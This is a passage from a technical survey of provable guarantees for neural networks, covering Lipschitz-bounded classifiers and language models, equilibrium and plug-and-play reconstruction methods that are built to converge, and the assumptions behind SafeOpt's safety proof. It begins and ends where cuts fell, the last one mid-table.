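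A sandwich layer puts the activation between two matrices and takes both from one larger matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1, so one can grow only if the other shrinks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters had slightly higher ordinary and certified accuracy than an SLL network with 1.1 billion.

Limiting each layer separately excludes some networks whose overall constant is small. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the LipSDP condition for a whole group of layers into the weights. Any positive definite matrix can be written as LDLᵀ, where L is triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is block-diagonal, so it is enough to check D rather than the full matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the diagonal entries of D are a and c − b²/a. The formula for the weights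 keeps every block of D positive, which guarantees the bound. According to Juston and colleagues, the formula can produce every network that satisfies the LipSDP condition, apart from degenerate cases. On 121 tabular data sets, accuracy was 3% to 13% higher than with SLL, but this doesn't show how the method performs on large images.

| Method | Status of the bound |
|---|---|
| Penalty on the weights | Only encouraged |
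| Spectral normalization by power iteration | Approximate, with the true norm at or above the target |
| Matrix exponential, cut short | Approximate |
| Matrix exponential in full, Cayley transform | Exact |
| SLL, sandwich and LDLT layers | Exact |
| Optimizer that multiplies by rotations | Exact if the rotations are |

"Exact" here means that the bound always holds in exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows with counterexamples that the slack in a certificate does not absorb rounding errors.

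### LipNeXt

For years, networks with exact bounds were small, and making them larger brought little improvement. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion parameters and reported the best results of this kind so far on four standard data sets.

Each of LipNeXt's 32 blocks multiplies the channels (the numbers the network holds for each image position) by an orthogonal matrix, moves some channels one position up, down, left or right, and then undoes the multiplication. It then multiplies the channels by another orthogonal matrix and applies an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of them. The shifts replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its grid of weights has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible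 change of sign. Averaging neighbouring pixels, for example, does not preserve distances, because it turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. Removing the shifts reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The optimizer updates the weights by multiplying them by small rotations. It computes each rotation with a matrix exponential, and saves time by truncating the series when the update is small. Only the shortest truncation, which stops at the squared term, can stretch a vector. Hu and colleagues use it only for updates so small that the stretch is at most about two parts in ten million. At the end of each pass through the training data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The Lipschitz bound is therefore approximate during training, but exact up to rounding after the last replacement.

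Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least the stated radius. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by about two thirds of a step each.

| Data set | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
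|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 with synthetic images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

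On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the number of parameters raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set, and adding synthetic training images from a diffusion model largely solved the problem. An older network built from almost-orthogonal layers, AOL, still did better than LipNeXt at 108/255 without extra data, with 49.0%, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%. (Anyone who builds AOL from the formula in the LipNeXt paper should change its exponent from −1 to −1/2, as in Brau and colleagues' version. With the printed exponent, a single weight of 0.1 becomes 10 instead of 1.)

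For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two radii. The two-billion-parameter model for radius 36/255 had 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, and the model for radius 1 had 41.0% and 22.4%. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, radius 1 corresponds to changing every colour value by only two thirds of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

LipNeXt's lead over earlier networks varies between comparisons. At radius 1, it raised certified accuracy from 14.2% to 22.4%. At radius 36/255, it beat BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network, by 3.6 points, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet also trained on synthetic images.

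LipNeXt's speed is a clearer advance. On a machine with eight H100 processors, the one-billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, and the larger model took 17.8 minutes. BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as the smaller LipNeXt, took 10.5 minutes.

### Where the lost accuracy goes

Ordinary classifiers have passed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, so networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound still trail by a wide margin. But the best ordinary classifiers were trained on far more data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

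In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training one architecture with and without Lipschitz constraints to label every pixel of street photographs. The constrained network labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, against 94.4% for the ordinary one. It fell much further behind, with 51.8% against 64.6%, on the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes, which counts small classes as much as large ones.

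Training choices account for part of the lost accuracy. The margin certificate requires a margin of at least √2 times the radius, which is 0.2 for a radius of 36/255 and 1.4 for a radius of 1. Training for the larger radius widens the margins on some images but causes the network to misclassify others. LipNeXt's two ImageNet results differ by 16 points in ordinary accuracy, even though both models satisfy the same bound of 1. Massena and colleagues controlled the same trade-off with a single number that scales the scores inside the training objective. Their comparison above used the setting that favours accuracy, and they found that network too brittle to certify at useful radii. It was still less accurate than the ordinary network, so tuning the objective doesn't recover all of the lost accuracy.

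Larger networks recover some of the lost accuracy. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But going from one to two billion parameters on the full data set added only about one percentage point to each, and at that rate scale alone would not close the gap soon.

A guarantee that is strong on average can also be weak for a particular class. Massena and colleagues certified 81.8% of pixels in street scenes at radius 0.1. For the class "person", the overlap was 47.4% without an attack, but the guaranteed overlap at the same radius was only 3.8%. Real attacks may reduce the overlap less than that, but anyone relying on the network to find pedestrians would have almost no guarantee.

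### How Muon limits the weights

Transformers need more changes, because ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites several studies that use Lipschitz control to certify vision transformers. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Newhouse and colleagues trained their language models with the Muon optimizer, which converts each update into a matrix whose singular values are all about 1, then multiplies it by the learning rate η. The update therefore has a spectral norm of at most η. Weight decay, a standard technique, also multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Since the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms,

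‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η.

Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

‖W_new‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W‖ − 1/λ).

If the norm starts at or below 1/λ (10 when λ = 0.1), it never exceeds that limit. If it starts higher, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ.

The argument requires ηλ to be at most 1 and the update's norm to be at most η. Muon computes its updates approximately, and in the version that Newhouse and colleagues used for their larger models, the update's singular values can reach 1.145η, which raises the limit to 1.145/λ. Adam gives no comparable guarantee, because it controls the size of individual entries instead of the norm. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 update with every entry equal to η has norm 1,000η.

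For tighter limits, Newhouse and colleagues used spectral normalization or their own soft cap. Normalization shrinks all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, while the soft cap mainly shrinks the large ones. At one setting, the soft cap reduces a singular value of 1 to 0.973 but leaves one of 0.1 almost unchanged.

### Why the bound for a language model explodes

Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 145 million parameters and limited the norm of every matrix to about 1, which gave a Lipschitz bound of 10. It correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer trained on the same amount of text. Raising the limit to 8 increased accuracy to 36.5% and the bound to 10¹¹⁰. With a limit of 16, the model matched the ordinary transformer's accuracy, but its bound was the 10²⁶⁴ mentioned earlier.

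They calculate the model's Lipschitz bound one residual connection at a time. The model has 24 residual connections, which alternate between attention and a two-matrix block called an MLP. Each connection outputs 23/24 of its input plus 1/24 of the block's output. If the block has Lipschitz bound B, the connection multiplies the bound for the whole network by 23/24 + B/24. When all norms are at most 1, B is at most 1 for both kinds of block, so adding layers doesn't raise the bound.

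With norms of 16, an MLP block has B = 16 × 16/1.13, or about 227. The division by 1.13 comes from rescaling the activation function. Each MLP connection multiplies the bound by about 10, so all twelve together multiply it by about 10¹².

Attention contributes almost all the rest, because its bound depends on the size of its inputs. If the proven limit on the activations is x, the bound for an attention block is about 65,000x². This limit grows by a factor of about 47 for each pair of connections and reaches roughly 10¹⁸ at the last attention block. Putting norms of 16 into the formulas for all the layers gives about 10²⁷⁴, close to the reported figure.

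The measured activations are far smaller, at most 160, because real text comes nowhere near the worst case, in which every layer receives the input it amplifies most. Even with a proof that no activation ever exceeds 160, the same formulas would give a bound of about 10¹⁰⁶, because the matrices could still amplify the difference between two inputs.

Newhouse and colleagues measure vectors by their root-mean-square size, and a model like this one chooses among about 50,000 tokens. If the bound is 10²⁶⁴ and the top score leads by 5, the margin formula gives a radius of about 10⁻²⁶⁶. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate doesn't cover any change a computer could make to the input.

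For text, even the bound of 10 gives a radius of only about 0.0016 by the same calculation. The vectors for two unrelated tokens are typically about 1.4 apart, so the certificate would not cover replacing a single word.

These results don't show how accurate a tightly bounded language model can be, because Newhouse and colleagues chose several settings by trial and error and tested no model larger than 145 million parameters. On a smaller task, predicting Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, a transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower error than a published baseline, though that baseline may have been poorly tuned. Apart from their use in certificates, the weight limits also allowed the larger models to train without the usual normalization layers. Without the limits, the same design broke down during training.

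### What enforcement costs

| Cost | Example | When it is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Overlap of 51.8% instead of 64.6% in street scenes; 21.2% instead of 39.4% on internet text | Easy tasks, small radii, larger networks |
| Training time | 2.36 times as long per step with 30 images at a time | 1.09 times with 100 images at a time |
| Training data | Four times as much text to match the ordinary language model | Not tested |
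| Memory | Complex numbers in BRONet take about as much space as 64-bit ones | LipNeXt needs no complex numbers |
| Numerical precision | LiResNet, an earlier certified network, sometimes overflowed in a 16-bit format and needed 32 bits | LipNeXt trains in the 16-bit format |
| Architecture | No ordinary attention or batch normalization; residual connections need rescaling | Layers such as SLL have a residual connection built in |

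The extra training time falls with larger batches because the program computes the constrained weights once per update, however many images the batch contains. After training, most methods can store the finished weights, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one. SOC can't do this because it recomputes its series for each input, and layers that work on image frequencies must convert every input to frequencies and back.

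In return, certificates are fast to compute. Massena and colleagues' network labelled and certified a street scene in about 0.1 seconds. They compared it with randomized smoothing, which runs an ordinary network on many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Smoothing took about a minute per image at radius 0.1 and at radius 0.17. It certified a similar share of pixels to the Lipschitz network at radius 0.1, but a larger share at 0.17 (84.8% against 77.3%).

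## Building computations that are certain to converge

Testing a trained loop shows only that it converged on the inputs tested. An architecture can instead be designed so that the loop converges for every permitted value of the weights, which means the proof doesn't depend on how training went. Some deep equilibrium models do this by restricting the weights, but each restriction limits what the network can compute or how fast it runs.

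### Restricting the weights of an equilibrium model

Implicit graph networks, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2020, compute a state for every node of a graph, such as the atoms in a molecule. In a simple version, each pass averages the states of a node's neighbours, multiplies the average by a matrix W, adds the node's own input and applies ReLU. If the absolute values in each row of W add up to at most 0.9, each pass shrinks the largest coordinate difference between any two sets of states by at least 10%, so it is a contraction under that measure of distance. After every training update, the program projects W onto the nearest matrix that meets this limit. If the network adds up the neighbours' states instead of averaging them, the limit depends on how densely the graph is connected, and a W that guarantees convergence on one graph may not do so on another.

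The restriction weakens the influence of distant nodes. With a limit of 0.9, changing one node's input by 1 can move the final state of a node 50 links away by at most about 0.05.

Monotone operator networks, from Winston and Kolter (2020), allow much larger weights. The state must satisfy z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), and the weights come from the formula

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

where m is a positive number and training can set the matrices A and B freely. For any vector v, the formula keeps vᵀWv at or below (1 − m)‖v‖², because AᵀA can only lower it and B − Bᵀ contributes nothing. This is enough to guarantee exactly one fixed point.

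This condition does not guarantee that plain repetition converges. In one dimension, it permits W = −5, and z = ReLU(−5z + 1) has the single fixed point 1/6, but repetition starting from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The model needs damping, applied before the ReLU. If each step moves only a fraction s = 0.2 of the way, the update becomes ReLU(0.2 − 0.2z), which cuts the error fivefold each time. In general, s must be below 2m/‖I − W‖², so the guarantee also depends on a valid upper bound for that norm. Damped repetition can also be slow. If m = 1 and the norm is 10, the best guarantee is that each step multiplies the error by at most 0.995, so reducing the error a thousandfold could take nearly 1,400 steps.

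Positive concave models (Gabor and colleagues, 2024) keep the weights and states nonnegative and use activation functions that are concave on the nonnegative numbers, such as tanh(3z + 0.1). This function's slope at zero is almost 3, so it is not a contraction. But at zero it is above the line y = z, and it bends downwards as z increases, so it crosses the line only once among nonnegative numbers, near 0.996. Applying the function repeatedly converges to that point from any nonnegative start. The function also has two negative fixed points, so the guarantee fails if a state can become negative. The drawback is that no weight can be negative, so one part of the state can never suppress another through the weights.

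### A contraction at several resolutions

None of these designs requires a contraction in ordinary Euclidean distance, but the one in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) does. It modifies MDEQ, an image classifier that keeps states at up to four resolutions and passes information between them. Sato and Iiduka bounded the Lipschitz constant of each operation and changed the operations whose bounds were too large.

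Normalization was the worst operation because it divides a group of values by their standard deviation, which can amplify a small change more than 300 times when the values are nearly equal. Sato and Iiduka subtract the mean but skip the division, which reduces the Lipschitz constant to 1. They also project the convolution weights after each update, replace sums in the residual connections with weighted averages, and reduce ReLU's slope. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, they varied only that slope.

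| Model | Lipschitz bound of one pass | Accuracy | Training speed | Passes at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDEQ | None given | 93.23% | 1× | 18.0 |
| MDEQ with a penalty on the Jacobian | None given | 91.86% | 2.22× | 7.0 (the maximum allowed) |
| Lipschitz MDEQ, slope 1 | 14.43 | 93.73% | 1.28× | 15.5 |
| Lipschitz MDEQ, slope 0.4 | 1.0 | 91.44% | 3.33× | 4.8 |
| Lipschitz MDEQ, slope 0.1 | 0.03 | 90.47% | 4.75× | 2.0 |

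Only the last model in the table has a bound below 1, which guarantees that it converges. It trained 4.75 times as fast as MDEQ but was 2.8 percentage points less accurate. With a constant of 0.03, the second pass can change the state by at most 3% as much as the first did, so this model does little that an ordinary network with two blocks couldn't do.

On ImageNet, a model with a bound of 0.794 was slightly more accurate than MDEQ (62.86% against 61.83%) and trained 1.15 times as fast. But Sato and Iiduka stopped MDEQ after 14 passes instead of the usual 22 to 30, which may have lowered its accuracy. Removing the limit on the convolution weights raised the model's accuracy to 64.21% and sped up training. Sato and Iiduka recommend removing the limit in practice, though they acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully guarantee the faster convergence they observed.

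Their programs also used Anderson acceleration, which extrapolates from several earlier states, whereas the theorem they cite covers plain repetition. A contraction has the same single fixed point whichever solver is used, so this mismatch is less serious than it might be otherwise. A proven contraction constant also allows the error to be bounded using the residual, as in Conrad's stopping rule. With a constant of 0.794, the distance from the state to the fixed point is at most 4.9 times the residual.

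A small constant should also make the one-step gradient accurate. With a constant of 0.03, this shortcut changes the signal sent back through the fixed point by at most about 3%. Yet using it lowered accuracy from 90.47% to 87.26%, and the bound doesn't explain the drop.

### Plug-and-play reconstruction

Researchers in medical and photographic imaging have argued for years about which convergence conditions can be met. They want to recover an image x from measurements y = Ax + noise, where A describes the scanner or camera. A often loses information. For example, an MRI scanner may skip some of the image's frequencies to make the scan faster.

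A classical method minimizes the sum of two terms. One is the misfit to the data, usually f(x) = ½‖Ax − y‖², and the other is a penalty φ(x) on implausible images. The method alternates a gradient step on f with a *proximal step* on φ, which replaces an image v by

prox(v) = the x that minimizes φ(x) + ½‖x − v‖².

This looks for a more plausible image near v, much as a denoiser does. In 2013, Venkatakrishnan, Bouman and Wohlberg proposed using a ready-made denoiser D in its place. The simplest version of such a plug-and-play method repeats

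x_new = D(x − η∇f(x)),

where η is the step size. These methods often give excellent images, but a general denoiser is not the proximal step of any penalty, so the classical convergence proof no longer applies.

### A Lipschitz condition on the removed noise

Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers*, put their condition on the noise that the denoiser removes, x − D(x). Suppose that this has Lipschitz constant ε as a function of x, and that the curvature of f lies between μ and L in every direction. One pass then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

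max(|1 − ημ|, |1 − ηL|) · (1 + ε).

Some step size brings the bound below 1 if μ is positive and ε < 2μ/(L − μ). When μ = 0.5 and L = 1, ε can be anything below 2. If the scanner skips a frequency, changing that frequency doesn't affect f, so μ = 0 and the bound can't fall below 1.

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems exclude compressed sensing, which reconstructs images from deliberately incomplete measurements, but they still tested the method on compressed-sensing MRI. Their experiment to validate the theory also falls outside it, because the images had Poisson noise (the randomness of photon counts), and a pixel with a count of zero adds no curvature to f. The brightest pixel averaged one photon, so more than a third of the counts would be zero.

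They list deblurring among the tasks that meet the condition, while a later paper lists it among those that don't. Both can be right, depending on the blur. If the blur reduces the finest detail to 1% of its strength, μ is positive but only 0.0001, which limits ε to 0.0002, so the denoiser can do almost nothing. Ryu and colleagues also analysed another algorithm, ADMM, for which ε need only be below 1, but μ must still be positive.

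They controlled ε with a form of spectral normalization. The common shortcut for convolutions uses the norm of the weights rearranged into a matrix, which underestimates the true norm. In one four-layer network, it left norms of 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31, whose product is 33 instead of the intended 1. Their version estimates the norm of the convolution itself, with one step of power iteration per training pass. It increased the training time of a 17-layer denoiser from 4.08 to 5.17 hours.

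Such an estimate can still be too low, so they also measured ε during reconstruction runs on one image. The measurements proved that BM3D, a classical denoiser, violates the condition ε < 1, but they could not prove that the trained networks satisfy it because they were only samples.

The constraint did not reduce image quality. Imaging researchers measure quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where a 3 dB increase means about half the squared error. On one MRI test with ADMM, the constraint raised the larger network's score from 19.86 to 19.91 dB and the smaller one's from 16.68 to 17.77 dB.

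### Descent instead of contraction

Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis (2021), in *Gradient Step Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play*, argued that looking for a unique solution is too restrictive when the data leave many images possible. Their denoiser has the form

D(x) = x − ∇g(x), with g(x) = ½‖x − N(x)‖²,

where N is an ordinary denoising network. Each pass takes a gradient step on g and then a proximal step on f, which lowers the objective F = f + λg, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

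The theorem requires f to be convex, F to be bounded below, and the gradient of g to have a finite Lipschitz constant L, which can be far above 1. For step sizes below 1/(λL), F never rises and the changes to the image shrink to zero. The denoiser D doesn't have to be nonexpansive. In one dimension, for example, if g has second derivative −0.5 at some point, D has slope 1.5 there and pushes nearby values apart, but the algorithm still lowers F.

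The step size can be chosen without knowing L. At every step the program checks whether F has fallen by a required amount, and if not, it reduces the step size and tries again. Hurault and colleagues prove that this search always succeeds and that the theorem still holds when it is used. Their proof that the images themselves converge also assumes that the sequence of images stays bounded.

The design needs extra computation because applying D takes a backward pass through N as well as a forward one. Training took about a week on one graphics processor. Making g itself a neural network is simpler, but that version denoised poorly in tests.

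### Learned proximal networks

In *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers*, Pritchard and Parhi (2026) object that existing guarantees generally require conditions that nobody can verify in practice. The objection is fair for the limit on ε but too harsh on Hurault and colleagues, whose program checks the required decrease as it runs.

Pritchard and Parhi's solution is to make the denoiser an exact proximal step. Their three-stage construction extends learned proximal networks, which Fang, Buchanan and Sulam introduced in 2024.

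1. Build a network ψ that turns an image x into a single number and is convex in x. Each layer computes σ(Wz + Hx + b), where z is the output of the previous layer. The entries of W must be nonnegative, and σ must be convex and never decrease. H and b can have any sign. If every entry of z is convex in x, these rules make every entry of the next layer convex too.
2. Add a multiple of the squared length to get Ψ(x) = ψ(x) + (α/2)‖x‖², with α between 0 and 1.
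3. Use the gradient of Ψ as the denoiser, so D(x) = ∇ψ(x) + αx. Standard software computes it by backpropagation.

The penalty that belongs to this denoiser is φ(x) = Ψ*(x) − ½‖x‖², where Ψ*(x) is the largest value of ⟨x, v⟩ − Ψ(v) over all v. Substituting φ into the definition of the proximal step gives

φ(x) + ½‖x − v‖² = Ψ*(x) − ⟨x, v⟩ + ½‖v‖².

By the definition of Ψ*, the right-hand side is at least ½‖v‖² − Ψ(v), with equality when x = ∇Ψ(v). So D(v) minimizes the right-hand side, as a proximal step must. For instance, if ψ is zero and α = 0.8, the denoiser multiplies every image by 0.8. The penalty is then 0.125‖x‖², and 0.8v minimizes 0.125‖x‖² + ½‖x − v‖².

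The denoiser can still move two inputs farther apart. In Pritchard and Parhi's experiments, the activation function's slope rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of 0.1. If ψ is this function alone, in one dimension and with α = 0.8, the denoiser has a slope of up to 10.8.

Convergence follows because each new image minimizes the proximal objective, so it does at least as well as the old image. If the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant L, this gives

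F(x_new) + ½(1 − ηL)‖x_new − x‖² ≤ F(x), where F = ηf + φ.

When η is below 1/L, every step that changes the image lowers the objective. Because α is below 1, φ grows quickly enough on large images to keep the sequence bounded. The squared step lengths therefore have a finite sum. This doesn't prove convergence, since steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a finite sum of squares but cover an infinite distance. The last part of the proof uses the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which rules out objectives flat enough to allow a path of infinite length. Pritchard and Parhi prove that the property holds whenever the activation function and f combine finitely many ordinary operations, such as polynomials, exponentials and maxima.

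The argument doesn't depend on training, so the only condition left to check is the step size. In their MRI experiments, the construction of A ensures that L is at most 1, and they use η = 0.99. For computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs a slice of the body from X-rays at many angles, they estimate the norm of A by power iteration and rescale A to make it 1. With η = 0.99, the step size condition still holds if they underestimate the norm by up to about 0.5%.

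They tested the method on knee MRI scans with half or a quarter of the usual measurements, and on CT scans with either heavy noise or only 60 angles. They call the image quality competitive with the state of the art, but support this with example images instead of average scores. They also found the learned penalty too strong. A common remedy is to average the denoiser's output with its input, and they prove that the result is also a learned proximal network, so the guarantee still holds.

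### Applying the denoiser in patches

Fang and colleagues handled large CT images by applying a network built for 128 × 128 pixel images to overlapping windows and averaging the results. Pritchard and Parhi point out that this combined denoiser is not a proximal step, so the theorem doesn't cover it. They instead trained networks that process the full image at once, up to 512 × 512 pixels.

A three-pixel image shows the problem. Suppose one window covers pixels 1 and 2, another covers pixels 2 and 3, and within each window, raising either pixel by 1 raises the other's output by b. Raising pixel 2 then changes output 1 by b, but raising pixel 1 changes output 2 by only b/2, because the program averages the two windows' outputs at pixel 2. A proximal step is the gradient of a convex function, so its Jacobian must be symmetric. The Jacobian here is symmetric only if b is zero.

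The guarantee doesn't hold because pixels near the edge of an image lie in fewer windows than the rest. If every pixel lay in the same number of windows, as they would if the windows wrapped around the edges, the average would still be the gradient of a convex function and the guarantee would hold. An engineer who needs patches could therefore keep the guarantee by changing how the patches overlap.

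### A denoiser that averages pixels

In *Trainable Nonexpansive Denoisers for Contractive Image Reconstruction*, Sinha, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) also use contraction. Their denoiser replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels up to seven rows and columns away. A small network computes the weights from a separate *reference image*.

Averaging alone doesn't make a map nonexpansive. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) averages in this sense, since each row adds up to 1, but it sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is longer. Sinha and colleagues therefore make the matrix of weights symmetric and rescale it so that each row still adds up to 1. If a symmetric matrix has nonnegative entries and each row adds up to 1, its norm is 1.

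With the weights fixed, the averaging step shrinks every difference between two images except a uniform change in brightness. The data-fitting step shrinks every difference that A does not map to zero. Together, the two steps form a contraction as long as A does not map a uniform change in brightness to zero, a condition that holds in deblurring and in superresolution (recovering a sharp image from a low-resolution one). Unlike the theorem of Ryu and colleagues, this result doesn't require μ to be positive.

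The guarantee applies only once the reference image stops changing. For about the first 20 passes, the program uses the latest reconstruction as the reference, then keeps that reference fixed. From then on, the denoiser is linear in the image, and the loop has one fixed point for that reference. A different starting image or more passes before the reference is fixed could lead to a different reference and a different result.

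Sinha and colleagues compared several methods on ten photographs. The deblurring scores are for the lower of two noise levels.

| Method | Basis of the convergence claim | Deblurring | Superresolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurault and colleagues' denoiser | Descent on an explicit objective | 29.09 dB | 25.35 dB |
| CoCo-DRUNet with ADMM | Penalty on the Jacobian at training images | 28.61 dB | 25.20 dB |
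| Sinha and colleagues' denoiser | Symmetric averaging with frozen weights | 28.29 dB | 24.95 dB |
| SPC-DRUNet | Penalty on the Jacobian at training images | 27.77 dB | 25.01 dB |
| Total variation | Classical convex penalty | 26.26 dB | 24.07 dB |

The two methods that rely on a penalty diverged on one superresolution task despite their published convergence guarantees. Sinha and colleagues attribute the divergence to iterates drifting away from the images on which training had controlled the Jacobian.

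For these tasks, guaranteeing a unique fixed point reduced performance more than guaranteeing descent did. Their own denoiser, which has the unique fixed point, scored 0.8 dB below the best method in deblurring, or about 20% more squared error. It is also slow, taking 0.94 seconds per pass because each pass needs 113 evaluations of the network. The best method also has a convergence theorem, but it only guarantees reaching a stationary point, which may depend on the starting point.

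### Convergence to a poor image

Ryu and colleagues write that their theory "says nothing about the recovery performance" of the method. In their Poisson experiment, the smaller network scored 22.7 dB with one plug-and-play algorithm and 18.8 dB with ADMM, with the settings they chose for each algorithm.

A convergence guarantee that doesn't depend on training also covers untrained networks. For example, a denoiser that multiplies every image by 0.8 is a valid learned proximal network, and the loop provably converges with it for MRI with a single receiver coil and a step size of 0.99. The resulting image has zeros at every frequency the scanner skipped, and the other frequencies are dimmed by a fifth. A trained network fills in the skipped frequencies with more plausible values, but neither the measurements nor the convergence proof can confirm those details.

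Even a good network can have a poor fixed point. In Pritchard and Parhi's CT experiments, the images eventually got worse with more passes, although the objective kept falling as the theorem requires. They don't know whether the cause is the learned penalty, the training or the scanner model. Their CT images from the unmodified method used only 10 passes, compared with 100 for MRI. A hospital that ran the CT loop until it converged would get worse images than the ones in the paper.

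## Conditions about the world or the attacker

A designer can enforce a condition on a network's weights by choosing how to compute them. Other conditions, including those on the specifications and world models in more ambitious safety proposals, concern things outside the network. No designer controls how a machine will respond to an untried setting or what the next attack on a chatbot will look like, so these conditions can't have the best of the four statuses, enforced by design. They have to be supported by knowledge of the world or by measurements.

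### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

Engineers often tune a machine by running it with different settings. Bayesian optimization reduces the number of trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next setting. But a bad setting can crash a drone or harm a patient. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is designed so that, with a probability the user chooses, it never tries an unsafe setting. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune drones, other robots and deep brain stimulation.

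Let f(x) be the machine's performance at setting x, and let h be the lowest safe performance. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe. Each trial returns f(x) plus some noise, and SafeOpt then takes four steps.

1. It fits a Gaussian process, a model that gives every setting an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near settings already tried. The model depends on a *kernel* k(x, x′), a function that expresses how closely the performance at two settings is related.
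2. It computes a lower limit ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x), where β is a safety factor.
3. It adds x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the settings and L is a Lipschitz bound on f.
4. It looks at the safe settings that might be the best or might help to enlarge the set, and tries the most uncertain one.

For example, if h = 0, ℓ(x) = 0.6 and L = 2, every setting within 0.3 of x joins the safe set. These settings are safe if L is valid and the true performance never falls below ℓ, which requires a large enough β.

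### The norm of an unknown function

A finite number of noisy measurements can't rule out a dip in f at settings nobody has tried. SafeOpt's proof limits such dips by assuming that f belongs to a family of functions built from the kernel, and that its norm in that family is at most a known number B. If f is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the norm is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

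Without noise, the error |f(x) − μ(x)| is at most ‖f‖ · σ(x), so β = B is enough. Noise adds a second term to β. The program can calculate that term from the data and a limit on the noise, but it can't calculate B, because B describes the function it is learning. If σ(x) is 0.1, the first term gives a margin of 1 for B = 10 and 0.25 for B = 2.5.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, looked for a way to derive B from what engineers know but found none. Some of the many known formulas for the norm approximate it from function values at finitely many points. These formulas require exact values of f and generally give lower bounds, whereas safety requires an upper bound. Another formula is an integral over frequencies that penalizes rapid variation. It explains what the norm measures but gives no way to turn an engineer's knowledge of a machine into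 a number. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure SafeOpt's safety in practice while it relies on this bound.

The norm is hard to guess even in a simple case. Suppose the kernel is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and f has a single dip of depth 1. If the dip has the same shape as the kernel, the norm is 1. If the dip's standard deviation is 0.75, the norm is 1.26, and if it is 0.7, the norm is infinite. The steepest slope rises only from 0.61 to 0.87 as the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.7. An engineer who knows the dip's width to within 30% still can't bound the norm.

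### What happens when the bound is wrong

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt avoided the problem by setting β to a convenient value such as 2, 3 or 4. This invalidates the proof. To measure the consequences, they generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. When they calculated β from the formula, they set the formula to allow violations in at most 1% of runs.

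| Safety factor | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
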